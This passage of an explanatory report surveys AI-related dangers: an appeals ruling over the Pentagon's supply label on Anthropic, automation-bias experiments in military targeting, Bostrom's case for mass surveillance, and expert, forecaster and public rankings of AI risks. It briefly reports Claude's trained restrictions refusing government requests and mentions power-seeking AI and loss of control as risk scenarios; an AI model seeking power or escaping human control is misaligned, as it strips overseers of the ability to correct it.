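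The Pentagon kept the label in place under the 2018 law, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The best-documented refusals involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, so they are weak evidence about the military version. Katsas's better argument, which answers the point about installed models, was that the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic trains each of them.

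The majority also held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law, and that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

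Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to the rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

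The dispute shows how military competition can remove a limit on surveillance and discourage other companies from proposing one, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance of Americans. War also seems to have made the judges more reluctant to intervene. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed one company's financial losses against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

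### Officers who can't judge the advice

Lost skills could make war more likely if the person who approves a strike can no longer tell good advice from bad. In the largest relevant experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer.

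How much people relied on the AI depended on their knowledge of the technology, the difficulty of the task and how the researchers described the AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an officer too trusting if it teaches what the system can do but not where it fails.

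Colin Holbrook and colleagues published a more alarming result later that year in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their 558 participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to decide from memory whether to fire at each one. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

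Neither experiment tested serving officers, and no lives depended on the participants' answers. The second experiment's task was so hard that deferring to a second opinion was fairly reasonable, since participants didn't know the advice was random. Both studies measured trust at a single moment, so they can't show that using AI had weakened anyone's skill.

Some evidence comes from real operations. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three people. A Pentagon science panel found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. But people can also misread a system that is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computers showed it climbing.

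Lost skills and an arms race can multiply each other's harm. In an invented example, an AI recommends 1,000 strikes, and 20 are mistakes. Skilled reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes let 4 through, while less skilled reviewers who catch 20 percent let 16 through, four times as many. If an arms race also triples the number of recommendations and the error rate stays the same, the less skilled reviewers let 48 through, twelve times the original number. With skilled reviewers, the arms race would only have tripled that number, to 12.

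An arms race may also weaken the reviewers directly. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew its faults, which take time to learn. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models, officers might get a different model every few months, so even those with good judgement might never learn when to distrust it.

### Surveillance as protection

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes a way in which surveillance could save civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, or various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, civilisation might not have survived if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from metal, glass and an electric current. His argument for surveillance runs roughly as follows:

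1. A future technology may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction cheaply.
2. Among billions of people, at least a few would use it.
3. Once the method is widely known, nobody can make the world forget it.
4. Preventing every attack would then require watching nearly everyone, nearly all the time.

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI screens the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He argues that people might have to choose between something like this system and destruction, though he doesn't recommend building it and accepts that it could help a tyrant.

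The first premise is uncertain but hard to dismiss, since AI could give many more people expert help with biology. The fourth is the hardest to satisfy. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, there would be 8,000 attackers worldwide. Surveillance that caught 99 percent of them would miss 80. It would have to catch more than 99.99 percent to have even odds of stopping them all. Catching fewer would still save many lives if each attack destroyed one city, but it would hardly help if a single attack could start a pandemic that killed billions.

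Experience with mass surveillance is not encouraging. In 2014 an American oversight board reviewed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. AI that understands messages might help investigators much more than phone records did.

However, the police already had a suspect before the best-known attempt at mass murder with chemical weapons by a private group. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Police had found traces of sarin near its compound months earlier, so they needed to act faster against the cult rather than watch the whole population.

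Governments can also restrict access to the ingredients for weapons. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, which intrudes on far fewer people than making everyone wear a camera. This wouldn't work in Bostrom's example, where the ingredients are in every home. The case for mass surveillance therefore depends on weapons that can be made from such common ingredients, and these may never exist.

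Mass surveillance would also leave governments free to use such a weapon. Bostrom therefore pairs surveillance with much stronger global governance, which an arms race makes harder to achieve. Rival states won't readily let each other's inspectors watch their laboratories, so each might watch its own citizens closely while the most dangerous programmes stayed secret. In that case, people would suffer most of the harm of surveillance and get only part of the protection.

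### Military strength as protection

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue that democracies need a lead in AI to keep authoritarian states from dominating them. If they are right, military strength protects people from surveillance as well as conquest. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence for this. In 2022 Human Rights Watch documented how Russian forces put civilians leaving occupied areas through "filtration", searching their phones and collecting fingerprints and photographs of their faces. Ukraine's army, with its growing fleet of drones, has kept most of the country's people out of this system.

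But the example supports being strong enough to resist an invasion, a more modest aim than winning a race. A secure nuclear arsenal can presumably protect a democracy from invasion, as it does North Korea. A lead in AI might still protect against other pressure, such as cyberattacks or economic dependence. A lead would matter most if AI could give one country a decisive advantage over all the others, which remains in doubt.

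Military strength against foreign enemies also does nothing to stop abuses at home, and may make them easier. Automated forces that can defeat an invader might also obey a president who wants to stay in office illegally. Amodei has tried to deal with both dangers by selling AI to the military while calling for "bright red lines" on its use in democracies. His position is coherent, but his dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a supplier can't maintain it alone. Protection against abuses at home depends on courts and legislatures staying strong as the army does, and military urgency puts pressure on both.

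### Counting a harm with two causes

When a disaster needs two causes, removing either one prevents it. Phenylketonuria, for example, is an inherited condition in which a substance in ordinary food damages a child's brain. Because the damage requires both the genes and the food, all of it can be attributed to either one, and the two shares add up to 200 percent.

The same thing happens with the three dangers. Suppose four separate paths to catastrophe add up to a total risk of 10 percent.

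| What the path needs | Risk |
|---|---|
| The arms race alone | 4 points |
| The arms race and lost skills | 3 points |
| Surveillance alone | 2 points |
| The arms race and surveillance | 1 point |

Ending the race would remove every path that needs it, cutting the risk by 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 points. Ending mass surveillance would cut it by 2 + 1 = 3, and restoring lost skills would cut it by 3. These cuts add up to 14 points, 4 more than the total risk of 10, because the two paths with two causes are each counted twice. So although ending the race would remove 80 percent of the risk, the other two dangers contribute to more than the remaining 20 percent.

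The value of each remedy also depends on the others. In this example, restoring lost skills saves the full 3 points if the race can't be stopped, but nothing if the race has already ended, because none of the remaining paths depends on lost skills. Someone who thinks arms control is hopeless therefore has more reason to work on military training than someone who expects it to succeed.

Most remedies reduce a cause without eliminating it. Suppose that halving a cause halves the risk from every path that needs it. Halving the race would then cut the total risk by 4 points and halving lost skills would cut it by 1.5, but doing both would cut it by 4.75 instead of 5.5. The risk from the path that needs both causes would fall to a quarter of its original size, because the second halving applies only to the risk left after the first.

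One way to make the shares add up is a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. In this example, it would split each shared path equally between its causes, giving the race 6 points, surveillance 2.5 and lost skills 1.5. This is a reasonable way to divide blame but a poor guide to action, since ending the race would remove 8 points, not 6.

The sum must also include protective effects. If mass surveillance also prevented terrorist attacks that would otherwise add 1 point of risk, ending it would reduce total risk by 2 points instead of 3. The 8-point figure for the arms race assumes that both sides stop. If one side disarmed alone, the race would end, but that side would face an extra 5 points of risk from conquest, so the reduction would be only 3 points.

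## How experts, forecasters and the public rank the three

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an expert ranking of the three dangers. It surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, who put weapons and concentrated power near the top of the list and overreliance on AI near the bottom. Other surveys produce different rankings, and much of the difference comes from the wording of the questions, the time horizon and the choice of respondents.

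### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

The list had 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the categories closest to an arms race and a dictatorship.

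| Category | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of these three means little. Their average severity scores were even closer, at 3.49, 3.47 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the percentages together would also be a mistake because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out.

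Surveillance shares a category with disinformation, while lost skills fall mainly under two others, overreliance on AI and loss of human agency. None of these three categories was among the five most severe risks, so none averaged more than 3.44, and overreliance came 20th. Experts gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. A single expert put the chance for loss of human agency at 10 percent, or 5 percent with mitigations.

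Mitigations cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, to 7 percent, compared with about two-fifths for the other two categories in the table, weapons and concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues couldn't tell whether a large fall meant that a risk was easier to reduce. They also described the mitigations in one sentence, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. One expert thought AI companies could ease the race among themselves fairly easily, for example by jointly owning an insurer that policed its members' safety, but was less sure about rival countries. The fall may therefore reflect more optimism about races between companies than about races between countries.

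### Categories that don't match the three dangers

No category in the study corresponds to a military arms race. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies as well as states, and "weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from autonomous weapons to criminals' malware. Saeri and colleagues published five comments on the latter, chosen partly for being representative. Four are mainly about cyberattacks, and none discusses a war between great powers.

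Power centralisation is an equally poor match for dictatorship because it is defined to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Four of the five published comments are mainly about economic power. One expert noted that ten companies, most of them in AI, made up 38 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Another feared that big firms would squeeze out start-ups.

The size of the estimate also suggests that experts mostly had in mind outcomes milder than a permanent dictatorship. At 18 percent, it is sixty times the 0.3 percent that 80,000 Hours guessed for permanent rule, even though it covers five years instead of roughly a century. Disagreement may explain some of the gap.

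The surveillance category also includes propaganda and censorship, so an expert who rated it highly might have been thinking of fake election videos rather than cameras. Overreliance includes emotional attachment to chatbots, and loss of human agency includes AI making decisions that people would rather make themselves. Some experts did have loss of judgement in mind. One described automation bias, writing that AI is so nearly accurate that people gradually stop questioning it and trust it even when it makes large errors.

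### A million deaths and a surveillance state

Saeri and colleagues needed one scale for harms as different as deaths, discrimination and pollution, so they defined each level of the scale in ten areas. Four of those areas are shown here for the top three levels.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
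| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian lock-in | A state that watches everyone, or the end of privacy worldwide |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic, as would a nuclear war that killed 360 million people. The study can show how likely experts think a risk is to become catastrophic, but not how much harm it might cause beyond that threshold.

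The financial threshold may be especially easy to cross. One expert seems to have spread the $100 billion over the five years, or $20 billion a year, and judged that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. On this reading, ordinary cybercrime already counts as a catastrophe, and part of the 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is unrelated to war.

The scale may also understate lasting oppression. In the invented figures used earlier to compare war and dictatorship, a million deaths equal 40 million lost life-years, and the dictatorship would do that much harm in about five weeks. Saeri and colleagues accept that the harm from authoritarian lock-in might be closer to that of 100 million deaths, or ten years of the same dictatorship. Anyone who expects lock-in to last for centuries would rate the harm higher still.

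Lost skills have a different disadvantage, because none of the ten areas covers them. Surveillance can reach the top level through its effects on privacy, civil rights or democracy. If doctors could no longer diagnose patients without AI, that loss would reach the top level only if it caused enough deaths or enough harm of another kind. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts could picture security disasters on this scale more easily than gradual social change. Overreliance's 20th place is therefore weak evidence that experts consider lost skills unimportant, though it might have ranked low even on a fairer scale.

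### Severity compared with concern

All 272 experts also saw the full list and chose up to three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If everyone had made three choices at random, 12.5 percent of experts would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent and the category containing surveillance with 22.1 percent. Competitive dynamics dropped out of the top five, and overreliance rose to eighth.

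The two rankings differ partly because different people produced them. Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise; 84 reported expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 111 in overreliance. Someone who studies engineered viruses may be more alarmed by them than other experts are, so the severity ranking partly compares the outlooks of different specialists. The ranking by concern avoids this problem but includes opinions from people who know little about a particular risk.

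Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more noticeable to non-specialists, or that experts worried about harms the scale didn't capture. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance, because the scale could capture little of the harm from lost skills. One expert who chose overreliance described a gradual loss of judgement that becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI.

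Another expert chose loss of human agency because the problem was likely to be neglected and because the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years. That is a reason to act early even if the harm itself would not arrive by 2030. The severity question did not measure this kind of urgency.

A five-year horizon also understates slow dangers. In the earlier example of a profession that stops training people, only an eighth of its members retire within five years, but three-quarters do within thirty. An expert could be very worried about this decline and still rate the harm by 2030 as minor. A war or cyberattack, by contrast, could do all its damage well before then.

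### Other surveys of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Looking thirty years ahead, 73 percent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said this about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 86 percent said it about false information.

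This is better evidence about surveillance than the Delphi study, because the question described political control without mixing in disinformation or company profits. But respondents could express extreme concern about every scenario, so the 73 percent figure doesn't show they would have ranked authoritarian control above a great-power war. None of the five scenarios that worried them most was a war between states or a loss of skills, though they could rate only the scenarios the researchers listed.

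An open question avoids that problem by letting people name their own worries. In a survey of AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, 3,718 people answered one. Only 2.3 percent (about 86 people) named deskilling, and 0.2 percent (about 7) named geopolitics. This order is the reverse of what the Delphi severity ranking would suggest.

But both shares are tiny, and they depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. They might not have counted an answer about autonomous weapons under geopolitics, for example. Answers to open questions also reflect what comes to mind first. A computer scientist who sees students relying on chatbots every day may mention that before nuclear war, yet still rate nuclear war as worse when asked about both.

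The order changes again if researchers ask only about existential catastrophe. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 people who worked on AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused such a catastrophe and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to be the cause. The scenarios included a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse of AI outside war, and several ways people might lose control of it.

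The respondents split almost evenly between the scenarios and had little confidence in their answers. This near-tie is informative because they thought about the subject for a living, but it gives only the relative likelihood of each scenario. War could account for a fifth of the existential risk from AI whether the total risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. The survey had no separate scenarios for surveillance or lost skills, though its misuse scenario could include a permanent dictatorship. It took place before ChatGPT and the recent military uses of AI, so the same people might answer differently today.

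### Specialists and forecasters

People who study a danger often rate it higher than forecasters with good track records do. The clearest example is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters about catastrophes that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table shows the median estimates of the chance that each source of risk would cause such a catastrophe by 2100.

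| Cause | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |

Specialists ranked AI above nuclear weapons, while superforecasters did the opposite. When the question was about human extinction rather than a smaller death toll, both groups ranked AI higher, even though the list of risks and the deadline were the same.

Superforecasters may be wrong about this. Their records come mostly from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and AI has since progressed faster than many of them expected. Specialists know more about the mechanisms, but people already worried about a danger are more likely to spend their careers on it. The tournament is also little help in judging surveillance or lost skills, because its main questions were about numbers of deaths.

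The Delphi panel consisted of specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, so Saeri and colleagues warn that it may be more worried than experts in general. They describe its estimates as within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, which is a loose standard because a panel estimate of 21 percent would meet it even if forecasters said about 2 percent. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 much lower, at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but their threshold was around 800 million deaths, while the panel's was 1 million. These events are too different for us to judge from the estimates which group is better calibrated.

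A panel that is too pessimistic overall can still rank risks correctly if it exaggerates them all by about the same amount, but the Delphi experts may not have done that. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with few past cases, such as power centralisation. For cybercrime, people can at least start from a record of past losses.

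### The 80,000 Hours list

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how bad they are and by how much an extra person could achieve by working on them. It puts the risk of losing control to power-seeking AI first, and includes extreme power concentration among the core problems. It takes power concentration so seriously because AI could let a small group rule without anyone's cooperation, the result might be permanent, and very few people work on preventing it.

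80,000 Hours ranks great-power war lower, even though it considers such a war very harmful and likely to make other catastrophes worse. Governments, armies and research institutes already work hard to prevent wars, so one more person may make less difference. 80,000 Hours is concerned with mass surveillance mainly as a tool for holding on to power. Lost skills have no separate place on its list, where the nearest topic is gradual disempowerment.

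This order follows from the organisation's focus on the long-term future. Someone with the same facts who cared mostly about people alive today might reasonably rank war higher. The list is also the judgement of a small group with similar values, so its agreement with AI safety researchers is only weak evidence that either is right.

### What the public worries about

The public ranks lost skills much higher than AI researchers do. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 57 percent rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group to give their main reason in their own words, the most common answer, from 27 percent, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. That is about 15 percent of all adults surveyed, compared with the 2.3 percent of AI researchers who named deskilling in the London survey.

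The true gap is probably smaller, because Pew's category includes damage to relationships as well as skills. Still, in the same survey, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and only 16 percent expected it to make them better. Members of the public may notice the effects of AI on their children or colleagues, but few have any experience of military AI. AI researchers may be more confident that they can use the tools without losing their own abilities.

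In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48 percent of Americans said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, and 24 percent said it should be allowed to. This shows opposition to one military use of AI but doesn't measure fear of an arms race, because a person could oppose AI targeting and still want their country to stay ahead of China.

Opinion on surveillance depends heavily on the purpose given in the question. When Pew asked Americans in 2021 about widespread police use of facial recognition, 46 percent called it a good idea for society and 27 percent a bad one. AI Impacts asked researchers about much the same technology in the hands of authoritarian rulers, and nearly three-quarters were seriously concerned. The two groups may not disagree much, since someone can support police use of facial recognition and still fear how a dictator would use it.
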